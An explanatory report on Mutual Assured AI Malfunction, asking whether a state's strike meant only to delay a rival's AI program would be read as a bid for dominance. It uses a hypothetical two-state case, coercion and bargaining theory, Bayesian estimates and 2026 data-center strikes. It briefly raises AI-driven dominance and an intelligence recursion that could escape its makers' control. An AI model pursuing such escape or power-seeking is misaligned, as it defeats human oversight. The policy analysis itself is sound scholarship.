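# Why strikes meant only to slow a rival's AI program may be read as bids for dominance

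## What a limited strike on an AI program is, and what the target must judge

A limited strike on an AI program is an attack by one state on the computers, power supply, data or people behind another state's most advanced AI, with the stated purpose of slowing that work and no intention of defeating the country. The idea drew wide attention after *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that the leading AI powers can already sabotage one another's projects, a condition it named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The attacking government knows roughly what it wants, but the target must judge from the physical damage and a public statement whether the attacker is trying to gain time or dominance.

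This report uses one imaginary case throughout. States A and B are rivals with nuclear weapons and large AI programs, and they are at peace. One night A disables several of B's largest training data centers, where B's companies build their strongest models. The next morning A's government announces that it wants only to slow B's AI program and has no designs on B's territory or government. A's own data centers keep running. A is the striking state, B is the target state, and the time B loses is the imposed delay. The case leaves open which state was ahead before the attack because several later arguments depend on that.

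### What an attack can reach

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers. Developers feed the model text and other data in small pieces called tokens, each about the size of a short word. The model predicts the next token, and a program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. In a second phase, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or software repairs, and the program adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely.

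All this takes compute, a word that covers both the specialized chips and the amount of calculation they perform. The usual unit for the amount is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For the first phase of training, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of weights in use for each token and D the number of tokens. With round numbers, a model that uses one trillion weights and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If one advanced chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 100,000 such chips need about 35 days. Take away half the chips and the same run takes 70. (Developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments and on serving customers, so a state that has lost half its chips could protect its main training run by sacrificing the rest.)

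Damage to chips therefore delays a program more directly than damage to any other part. An attacker can also hit the power supply, although the plants and lines that feed a data center usually serve other users too. Data is a poorer target because it is easy to copy. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Yandex restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and lost the other 3% for good, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). A half-trained model is a poor target for the same reason. Developers save its weights at intervals, and if a recent copy is in another building, they lose only the work done since that copy. An attacker can also kill or frighten researchers, which does lasting harm to a program but is very hard to present as a limited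 act.

A strike also cannot take away published methods or what B's engineers have learned about running large training jobs. If B's intelligence service has stolen a model from A, or B's companies have downloaded a publicly released one, copies may be on any number of drives. A's strike therefore reduces B's compute but leaves its knowledge largely intact, and the length of the delay depends mostly on how fast B can get new chips and somewhere to run them.

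### Four aims, one kind of damage

A's leaders could have ordered the same strike, on the same buildings, for any of four reasons.

| Aim | What A wants | When A would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | B reaches some level of AI later than it otherwise would | When the time A wanted has passed |
| Denial | B never reaches that level | When B gives up the goal for good and A can check |
| Parity | Neither state leads the other by much | When B is no longer ahead |
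| Dominance | A's lead grows until B cannot resist it | When B can no longer threaten that lead |

A limited aim leaves the target's survival, government and standing as a power intact. Delay and parity are limited aims, but dominance is not. Whether denial is limited depends on how important advanced AI becomes. A state can remain a great power without the most powerful forms of AI if AI turns out to be one more useful technology. But if advanced AI becomes the basis of economic and military strength, a state permanently denied it loses its standing, whatever the attacker intended.

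Aims can also change. In March, A's leaders may sincerely want a year's delay, but if they find by September that they are well ahead, someone in the cabinet will argue for keeping the lead. A government may also have more than one aim. The foreign ministry may want delay while the general staff wants something more, and B cannot know which will prevail.

As of early December 2026, no well-sourced public record shows a government attacking a rival's AI program in order to slow it, though Ukraine's strikes on Yandex make that claim harder to make with confidence. Russia struck first. From late September, its forces damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies in Ukraine, which its Defense Ministry called "a forced digital detox". President Volodymyr Zelensky explained Ukraine's response by saying "We hit back", as quoted in Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on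 Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). By October 18, Ukrainian drones had struck three Yandex sites, a site belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and another serving the social network VKontakte, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026).

Observers interpreted these strikes differently. A Reuters story published by KSL, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, described them as "appearing to target" Moscow's hopes of matching American and Chinese AI, and also reported Ukraine's explanation that it was responding in kind. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, placed them in a wider campaign against infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses depend on. Rivera (2026), in *Ukraine's Drone Strikes on Yandex Data Centers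 Disrupt Russia's Digital Core*, wrote that Kyiv described the attacks as a calculated effort to dismantle Russian AI infrastructure, which would make them the first known strikes of that kind. But Rivera's account is weak evidence for such a claim, and it is hard to reconcile with what Zelensky said. On the first day, it was not clear that the computers were the target. The Yandex site in Sasovo occupies part of the former premises of a machine-tool plant with links to the defense industry, and Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reported that the drones might have been meant for the plant.

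Like the motive, the size of the setback is unclear. The sites held roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity, and The Moscow Times relayed an estimate that full repairs would take up to six months. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) warned that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years, because Russia has trouble buying them. So a government in B's position may not know for some time whether it has lost months or years, and those two losses suggest different aims.

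The two countries were also already at war, and each had many reasons to hit the other's infrastructure. The same is largely true of Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. Russia still gives a military reason for its strikes. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reported in December that a data center Russia had hit in the city of Dnipro processed intelligence and satellite images for Ukraine's forces. A and B are not at war, so B's leaders have to explain A's strike using what they believe about A.

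### Preventive strikes

A's attack is a preventive strike, meant to stop a future threat when the other side has not attacked and is not about to. Strategists distinguish this from preemption, where an enemy attack is imminent and the defender tries to strike first. The preventive attacker has more time but much weaker evidence, because it is acting on a forecast.

The idea of preventive strikes predates AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States did not strike, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The beliefs that drive such plans can be wrong. The political scientist Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence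 Race and International Security* (2025), stresses that leaders act on what they expect of a technology, whatever its actual state. If A's leaders think B is about to gain the means to disarm them, they may strike even if no such means could ever work.

Attacks range from nearly undetectable to unmistakable. A cyberattack could degrade a training run in a way that B's engineers blame on their own mistakes. Sabotage of equipment and assassination are more visible, and missile strikes are the most visible. Mueller points out that covert attacks weaken deterrence by punishment, since the victim may not know whom to punish. Secrecy is also a problem for an attacker with a limited aim, because an anonymous attacker cannot promise anything. If A wants B to believe that it seeks only delay, A has to admit to the attack, and it must then deal with B's humiliation and B's need to respond in public.

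### Threats and assurances

B can rebuild its data centers after a strike, so A's success depends on what B chooses to do next. That makes the strike an act of coercion, whether or not A thinks of it that way. If B could never replace the data centers, the damage alone would achieve A's aim, whatever B believed.

The standard terms come from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he distinguished deterrence, a threat meant to keep an adversary from starting something, from what he called compellence, a threat meant to make an adversary act. A state can deter by drawing a line and waiting, but to compel, it usually has to move first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. A's strike is a form of compellence because B was already building and A has begun punishing it to make it stop or slow down.

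Pressure that lasts until the other side gives way needs a clear definition of giving way. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Schelling discusses, President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle and withdraw its offensive weapons from Cuba before he would lift the naval quarantine. Both governments could tell whether that had happened. The aim of "only delay" is much less definite, because it includes no act by B that would end the pressure and no date when it would end.

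Schelling also noticed that the Soviet government had some choice in how to interpret the quarantine. In its first reply, it treated the American action as an affront to Cuba and an act of piracy in the Caribbean. It thus avoided calling the quarantine a direct challenge to the Soviet Union, which would have obliged it to respond with force. B's leaders have a similar choice, at least for a few days. They can call the strike an act of war or a grave crime, and their choice will limit what they can do afterwards.

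To work, a threat must come with an assurance that compliance will end the coercion and will not be exploited. The political scientist Reid Pauly, drawing on Schelling, gives the example of "Stop or I'll shoot," which implies that the person who stops will not be shot (Edel-Hänni 2018, *Reid Pauly*, a profile for Harvard's Belfer Center). Without that implication, the person has no reason to stop.

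Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that strong states get their way through coercion only about a third of the time, and argues that coercion often fails because the target fears it will be punished even if it complies. Pauly's cases are attempts to end the nuclear programs of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more credible and severe also undermine the promise to withhold punishment. A faces this dilemma because, by disabling several heavily guarded sites in one night, it has shown that it can do so whenever it likes. Nobody in B will doubt the threat again, but nobody there can point to anything that would stop A from carrying it out after B has complied.

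### The commitment problem

War is expensive, so for almost any outcome of a war there is some settlement that would leave both governments better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments may fight instead of negotiating such a settlement.

The attacker, A, has private information about its own aim and a motive to misrepresent it to the target, B. A would announce that it wanted only delay if that were true, but it would also say so if it wanted dominance, since it would give up nothing by doing so and might keep B from reacting. B therefore can't learn which of the four aims is real from a statement A would make under all of them. If B's analysts put the chance of a bid for dominance at 20% before the announcement, they should still put it at 20% afterwards.

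The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. This can happen even when both sides are completely honest and fully informed. Suppose two states dispute a province that yields income of 1 a year for two years, and a war now would settle who holds it for both years. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance next year, after its rival has armed. Fighting costs each side 0.1.

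If the declining state fights now, it can expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole income, 1. Next year the rival need only offer what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1, so the declining state attacks. Both states would do better if the rival handed over all of this year's income and 0.4 of next year's. The declining state would get 1.4, and the rival would get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it could expect from a war now. But next year the rival will be strong enough to keep 0.9, so it will have no reason to hand over the promised 0.4. Both states can foresee this, so the declining state has no reason to believe the promise.

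Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that several seemingly separate causes of war share this structure, and that the size and speed of the shift in power are what matter. The rising side can compensate the declining side gradually if power shifts slowly, but in a fast shift it cannot offer enough now to make up for what the declining side will lose later.

Libya is an example from outside AI. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped the rebels who overthrew and killed him. Western governments may have meant what they said in 2003, but they had not bound their successors, and Libya had less to bargain with once it had given up the programs.

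A and B face this problem twice. Before the strike, B is the rising state, or A fears that it is. B could promise never to use superior AI against A, but A has no reason to think B would keep that promise once it was superior, so A attacks. After the strike, B's program has stalled and A's has not, so A is now the state pulling ahead. Its promise of "only delay" therefore requires B to trust it with a lead, even though A attacked because it would not trust B with one.

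### What B's leaders must answer within days

B's government cannot wait for historians. Its remaining data centers may be next, its generals want orders, and its allies and its public expect an answer. Before it can choose between complying, rebuilding in secret, bargaining and hitting back, it needs at least a working answer to three questions:

1. What does A want?
2. Will A stop?
3. What would compliance cost?

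B can learn little about A's aims from the damage, and almost nothing from A's announcement. It will look instead for conduct that would set back a bid for dominance, so it will watch what A does with its own AI program in the weeks after the attack. B will also look at what A spared, but a state seeking dominance might spare a good deal on the first night, if only to keep B from retaliating.

Even a government that wants only delay may strike again. If B rebuilds, A faces the same choice as before, but now with a precedent for striking. Much of Schelling's chapter is about what he called salami tactics, a series of intrusions that are each too small to justify a violent response but together wear away a commitment. If B doesn't respond to the first strike, a second becomes easier for A to order. B's leaders may therefore feel bound to respond to an attack they could otherwise have absorbed.

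Even if B trusted A completely, it would have to consider how much it would lose by complying. Most governments could survive a six-month pause in training new models if their existing models kept running in hospitals, factories and the army. But a pause with no end date, while A continued, might leave B unable to refuse whatever A demanded next. B has to estimate how much worse that would be without knowing how much a lead in AI is worth or how quickly it grows, and the experts its leaders consult will disagree on both.

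## The case that threatening limited strikes preserves a balance of power

B's leaders would find their questions easier to answer if the two governments had agreed beforehand on what an attack on an AI program means. Proponents of MAIM want states to do roughly that. They argue that a state is protecting its own survival when it sabotages a rival's attempt to be first with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people in nearly all intellectual work, and that the rival can recognize this and end the sabotage by giving up the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks, since a threat that works makes an attack unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics in September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization where Adam Khoja also works.

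### Why a rival would not wait

The argument starts from what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. Its superhuman scientists and engineers could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, so Hendrycks and Khoja do not rest the argument on any single weapon. In the worst case, the state could escape nuclear deterrence altogether. A nuclear power deters attack as long as enough of its missiles would survive to hit back, which is why it hides them in submarines and on mobile launchers. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks described AI that could find the submarines and launchers, or design a missile defense good enough to weaken the retaliation.

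Some strategists doubt that even superintelligence could make a disarming attack work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat it. But they add that a government that mistakenly fears such an attack could still be quick to shoot in a crisis.

The danger comes from how far one state is ahead of the other, whatever level either has reached. Wildeford and Delaney work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they doubted that the gap would become large, since China was then only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a six-month lead could matter more in an intelligence recursion, where AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks'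 example in the interview is a company that goes from about 200 human researchers to 100,000 AI ones, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has discussed AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that rate, a rival six months behind would be missing five years of research at the earlier pace. A recursion could also escape its makers' control, which would alarm their allies as much as their enemies.

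A state on the verge of such a lead could promise to use it peacefully, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect no rival to believe the promise. They say an American promise would not reassure Russia. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the usual outside pressures could not make a state keep its word once nobody could resist it. He considers whether the United States could build into its models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and a second rule to block any successor that lacked the first. He suspects that Washington would be reluctant to constrain itself that much.

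Finally, the rival has the means to act. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would rather spend the time and money on the race. So a government that expects to lose everything, doesn't believe the promises and can reach the project will sabotage it. Because everyone can foresee this, Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default condition and say that it needs no treaty.

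The last inference is the weakest. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless", and they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. But they think a government might risk war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The argument is therefore much stronger when a state can see that its rival's AI is recursively improving itself than it is for an ordinary large training run.

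### Why the proponents call it self-defense

Critics at the research institute RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the aggressor is the state bidding for total dominance, which coerces everybody else, and that the saboteur is trying to keep some balance of power.

They call such sabotage preemption, while the original paper's abstract calls it preventive. Only preemption responds to an imminent threat, and recursion is meant to be that threat. On this reasoning, A has a fair claim to self-defense if B has just handed its AI research to autonomous systems, but a very weak one if B was training its next chatbot. The claim therefore depends on what B was doing, which A leaves out when it announces that it only wants to slow B's program.

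Wildeford and Delaney object that governments today regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is fair, but the norms of the nuclear age took decades and several frightening crises to form, and an attack on an AI program could easily come before comparable norms exist.

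The strongest part of the case is that the threat is mutual. Under MAIM, B does not have to trust A with whatever lead the strike creates. B still has its hackers and missiles, and if A uses the lead to begin its own recursion, B can sabotage that too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the expected result as a reciprocal slowdown, whereas an ordinary race would push both sides to go faster. Of the four aims A might have, this result fits parity, and B's own power to attack enforces it, which assures B more than anything A could say. The argument assumes that B can find out what A is doing and reach the right machines, and that it would dare to attack them.

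### How B could recognize a limited attack

Two states that can each wreck the other's AI program might still go to war by accident, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to make sabotage easier to interpret.

The proposal would have states spell out an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it treats physical attacks as a last resort. If B knows the ladder, it can judge how restrained A is being by the rung A chooses. Hendrycks says in the interview that he wants deterrents to be credible and "minimally escalatory", and that there would be little need for physical strikes. But A disabled several of B's largest sites in one night, and B would have trouble seeing that as a first warning even if A used only cyberattacks.

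They would also tie attacks to recursion and distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses of AI. This fixes much of the problem with "only delay" as an aim, because it gives B something definite to stop. B could keep using AI in its hospitals and factories, and Hendrycks imagines the rivals still competing hard in robotics, chips and drones.

Other measures limit the harm. States would build data centers away from cities, so that an attack on a site's power supply would not black out homes. Nuclear planners had a similar idea, called city avoidance, which was to aim at military bases instead of populations. States would also accept inspection. Hendrycks cites as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory. Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to verify where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. Finally,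 states would agree not to fortify their AI projects. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that if talking fails, early, small attacks can show B that it has crossed a line. They also hold that MAIM does not depend on B knowing who attacked. Each claim is plausible, but they do not fit together well. The risk of sabotage can discourage B whoever the saboteur might be, but A would have to admit to an attack for B to understand it as a message. A private admission might suit both governments, because B's leaders would learn what A wanted without having to answer in public.

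### Why a vague red line might deter

A common objection to MAIM is that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, so B can creep toward superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer first that recursion is a usable red line, and that in most projections it takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also answer that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. Courts also enforce imprecise standards, such as laws that require people to be "reasonable". Delaney adds that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is more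 careful than it would be if nobody ever fired.

A vague red line can stop a rival much earlier than a clear one. Suppose B can approach recursion in ten steps, and A has announced that it will attack at the tenth. B can safely take nine. If B instead knows only that A will attack at one of the ten steps, and thinks each equally likely, then taking three steps carries a 30% chance of attack and taking nine carries a 90% chance.

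Once A has attacked, the vagueness of its threat becomes a disadvantage. B wants to know how much it can rebuild without provoking another strike, and "somewhere between one step and ten" doesn't tell it. Although a vague threat can deter, an assurance has to be definite enough for the other side to act on. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a line can be too vague, and give the example of "AGI", AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, as a threshold that would shape nobody's expectations. They want continuing talks to clarify the lines over time, but those talks would be much harder to hold after a strike than before one.

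The examples are also weaker than they look. No state has brought down the American power grid by cyberattack, but in the interview Hendrycks himself gives another reason for this: the great powers' economies depend on one another. An attack on a grid is also plainly hostile, however vague the penalty, while AI research is not. Rendall and colleagues argue that the early stages of recursion may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers. A company could move gradually from AI-assisted research to fully autonomous research, and its own managers might disagree about when that happened.

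### Delaney's odds

Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and gives each a rough credence, or degree of belief. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads in AI and China is the attacker.

| Premise | When it holds | Credence | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects disempowerment | China expects that sole American superintelligence would end Communist Party rule or China's standing as a great power | About 70% | 70% |
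| China attacks | Given that expectation, attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down | Given the attacks, Washington gives way and does not risk a world war | About 60% | 25% |

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, that figure is too low, because the United States has already lost six months if China's attacks succeed, which has a 42% chance. The 25% is the chance that the attacks succeed and the United States then gives way. The remaining 17% is the chance that they succeed but the United States refuses to give way, the outcome in which a limited strike is most likely to turn into a large war.

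The figure also leaves out the outcome that MAIM's proponents most want, in which the threat alone keeps the United States from racing and China never attacks. In that case, the premise about attacks fails as Delaney defines it. He recognizes that Washington might hold back because of the threat, but he does not include this possibility in his multiplication.

These estimates are one researcher's judgments, and raising or lowering each premise by ten points changes the result to 39% or 15%. Delaney treats whether the regime would last as a separate question, which he thinks depends on how well each side can check that the other is not secretly racing to superintelligence. He also separates the forecast from whether MAIM is desirable, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

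The 25% figure is also not the chance that the target believes the attacker's aim is limited, because Washington could be convinced that China wanted dominance and still back down out of fear. Most of Delaney's reasons for expecting Washington to back down concern fear of war, especially among American voters. He thinks Washington could save face by attributing the slowdown to its own worries about safety, much as Moscow in 1962 chose a description of the quarantine that did not oblige it to fight. One of his reasons does concern China's aims. He thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI as well, and he expects the United States to escalate if China attacked while racing ahead.

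### Does hardening reveal hostile intent?

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if a rival presses on, hardening its program and dismissing demands for transparency and negotiation while the sabotage grows more severe, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Those states could then justifiably consider what the essay calls sober next steps.

How much A can learn from B's hardening depends on how likely a frightened but harmless B would be to harden too. Suppose A's analysts put the chance that B is seeking dominance at 20%, and think that a B seeking dominance would harden 95% of the time. If a harmless B would harden only 20% of the time, seeing B harden should raise their estimate to 54%. If a harmless B would harden 80% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 23%. Each attack by A gives a harmless B more reason to harden.

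In September 2026, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the United Arab Emirates was revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI data center project because of the Iran war (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), the original plan was for one campus of about 26 square kilometers, but officials now expect to spread most of the project over several sites. They are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and some underground buildings, with the most sensitive facilities, such as military data centers, inside mountains.

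The Emirates want to be a leading AI power, but they already wanted that when the plan was a single open campus. The design changed after Iran attacked data centers on their soil, so an analyst would be wrong to take the new design as proof of a bid for dominance. The comparison isn't perfect, because Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a great power that also refuses to negotiate.

Preventing theft is another innocent motive for securing data centers, besides fear of attack. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls for protection strong enough to resist sophisticated state attackers, partly to stop them from stealing model weights. Hendrycks thinks the world would be less stable if AI companies could keep out a superpower's spies. But a government that left the weights exposed for the sake of stability would expose them to every capable thief, including those who would pass them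 on.

Even if a hardened B had no hostile plans, A would still have reason to worry, because it could no longer stop B if those plans changed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if hardening made projects resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which they call dangerously unstable. And some who favor hardening do have victory in mind. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative policy in which the United States would harden its AI projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation, and they note that this keeps open the option of a decisive American win.

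Fear of attack could explain why B refuses inspectors as well as why it protects its sites with concrete. Inspectors learn where facilities are as well as what they do, and a state that expects to be bombed has good reason to keep those locations secret. A would learn more by offering checks on what B's computers are running that don't reveal the sites' weak points, and by accepting the same checks itself. If B refused that offer, fear would be a much less plausible explanation.

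A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, went further than Hendrycks and Khoja in their essay. The commenter suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build a large underground data center, and that governments might come to regard such hardening as an act of war, though this would reverse their current view. A could then attack B over a construction site, perhaps years before any recursion, and B would have far less reason to see the attack as self-defense.

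## The case that the target will assume a bid for dominance

MAIM works only if B's leaders can recognize an attack on their AI program as self-defense. Skeptics expect them to see a bid for dominance instead. They argue that even careful analysts in B would become more suspicious after the strike and learn nothing from A's explanation. If A did prove its sincerity, those analysts would still have reason to prepare for the worst.

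### What the strike adds to B's suspicions

Suppose that before the attack B's analysts put the chance that A seeks dominance at 30%. They think there is a 60% chance that A would order this strike if it sought dominance, and a 20% chance if its aim were limited. A would risk war with a nuclear power in either case, but it would have much less to gain if it wanted only a year's delay.

Now picture 100 possible versions of A that all look the same to B. Thirty of them seek dominance, and 18 of those strike. Seventy have limited aims, and 14 of those strike. Since A has struck, B must be facing one of the 32 that do, and 18 out of 32 is about 56%. The same calculation in symbols is

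(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56.

The next morning A announces that its aims are limited. All 32 versions would announce that, so B's estimate stays at 56%.

A can lower the estimate only by doing something that a state seeking dominance would rarely do. Suppose half of the limited-aims versions would take a certain step, but only one in twenty of the others would. That leaves 7 of the 14 and about 0.9 of the 18, and the chance of dominance falls to about 11%. Any act that is ten times more likely from a limited-aims state has the same effect. Such acts are hard to find, because a state seeking dominance could also offer talks or spare the power grid while giving up very little. It would give up a great deal by halting its own AI program, but B would have to be able to confirm the halt.

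The result depends on numbers that nobody can measure, so it is worth seeing how far it moves when they change.

| Assumptions | B's belief in a bid for dominance after the strike |
|---|---|
| As above | 56% |
| B's starting belief is 10% | 25% |
| B's starting belief is 50% | 75% |
| A limited-aims A would strike with probability 0.5, because B has begun an intelligence recursion | 34% |

MAIM's best answer is the recursion case, in which B has handed its AI research to autonomous systems. Even a purely defensive A might well attack then, so B can infer little about A's ambitions from the attack. But A may get its facts wrong. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states watching one another's progress, which is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. If A attacks because it mistakes a large but ordinary training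 run for a recursion, B knows only that it did nothing to provoke an attack, so A's mistake looks to B like evidence of hostility.

Even an 11% chance that the strike is a bid for dominance might be enough to make B respond. B has to weigh the harm of ignoring a real bid against the harm of responding needlessly to a limited strike. If ignoring a real bid would be ten times as bad, B should respond whenever the chance of one exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. B's leaders could then think that A's aims were very probably limited and still act as if they weren't. This is the most troubling part of the skeptics' case, though it works only if a needless response would do relatively little harm, which isn't true of one that might start a nuclear war. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%.

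### Where the initial suspicion comes from

Before any strike, analysts in Beijing would already have plenty of material for judging what Washington wanted. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Less than two months later, Wang and two co-authors published the MAIM paper. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which explains the idea to general readers, calls MAIM "a deterrence framework designed to maintain strategic advantage". It also says that the framework should prevent escalation, but a Chinese analyst would probably pay more attention to the part about advantage.

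Officials' public statements can add to the target's suspicion. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China got ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin, writing for 凤凰网, took this as a sign of panic. Hu also noted some observers' more ordinary explanation, that Bessent wanted to persuade Americans to accept data centers near their homes. Even when a government talks this way to win an argument at home, it makes a bid for dominance seem more likely to the rival, who may remember the words if strikes come.

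High suspicion also affects how people interpret gestures of restraint. Later that month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for slower AI development. Within a day, Hu denied in another column for 凤凰网 that conscience had anything to do with it. Hu argued that American AI had become hard to control and that the United States lacked the electricity and industry to make good use of it. The call was weak evidence of official aims in any case, because company executives can't commit the US government to anything.

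### Why sincerity would not be enough

Suppose A does find a convincing gesture, and B's estimate drops to 11%. B still has to ask what a sincere A would do with the lead that the strike gave it. If B thinks there is a 40% chance that a sincere A, or the government that follows it, will eventually exploit that lead, the total chance that B ends up dominated is

0.11 + 0.89 × 0.4 ≈ 0.47.

That puts B almost back where it was before the gesture. Better evidence about A's present intentions can't remove this commitment problem, because the 40% concerns decisions that A's leaders haven't made yet. To reduce it, A would have to shrink the lead or bind its future governments.

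Hu gives an example of how such promises can fail. In 2015, under President Obama, the United States and China reached an understanding against economic espionage. In September 2026, Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, described Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology as legitimate targets for spying, and Hu declared that the understanding had been broken. The example is less clear than Hu makes it. The understanding concerned stealing secrets by cyberattack to give companies a commercial advantage, so Washington could say that it never covered spying for national security. American officials have also accused China of violating it. Still, each side believes the other broke the understanding, which makes it a poor model for a promise on which a country's survival might depend.

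### RAND's objections to MAIM

Three researchers at RAND published a critique of the MAIM paper in March 2025, the month it appeared: *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Michael Mazarr later summarized their objections and proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Their first objection is that the threat isn't credible because, without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. A may need to hit fewer targets if it wants only to delay B's largest training runs, which use relatively few sites. But a small attack causes little delay and suggests that more will follow, while an attack large enough to stop a national program would be hard to tell from the start of a general war.

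The RAND researchers also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. And they think the threat of attack could speed up the race. A state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could block the attack, so it has a reason to hurry. After a first strike, B would have that reason too, and A would see B's haste as confirming its fears.

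Their main worry is that years of such threats would lead each government to watch the other's AI program with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In the example, every leaked war plan and every intrusion into a data center would push B's 30% higher before A had struck.

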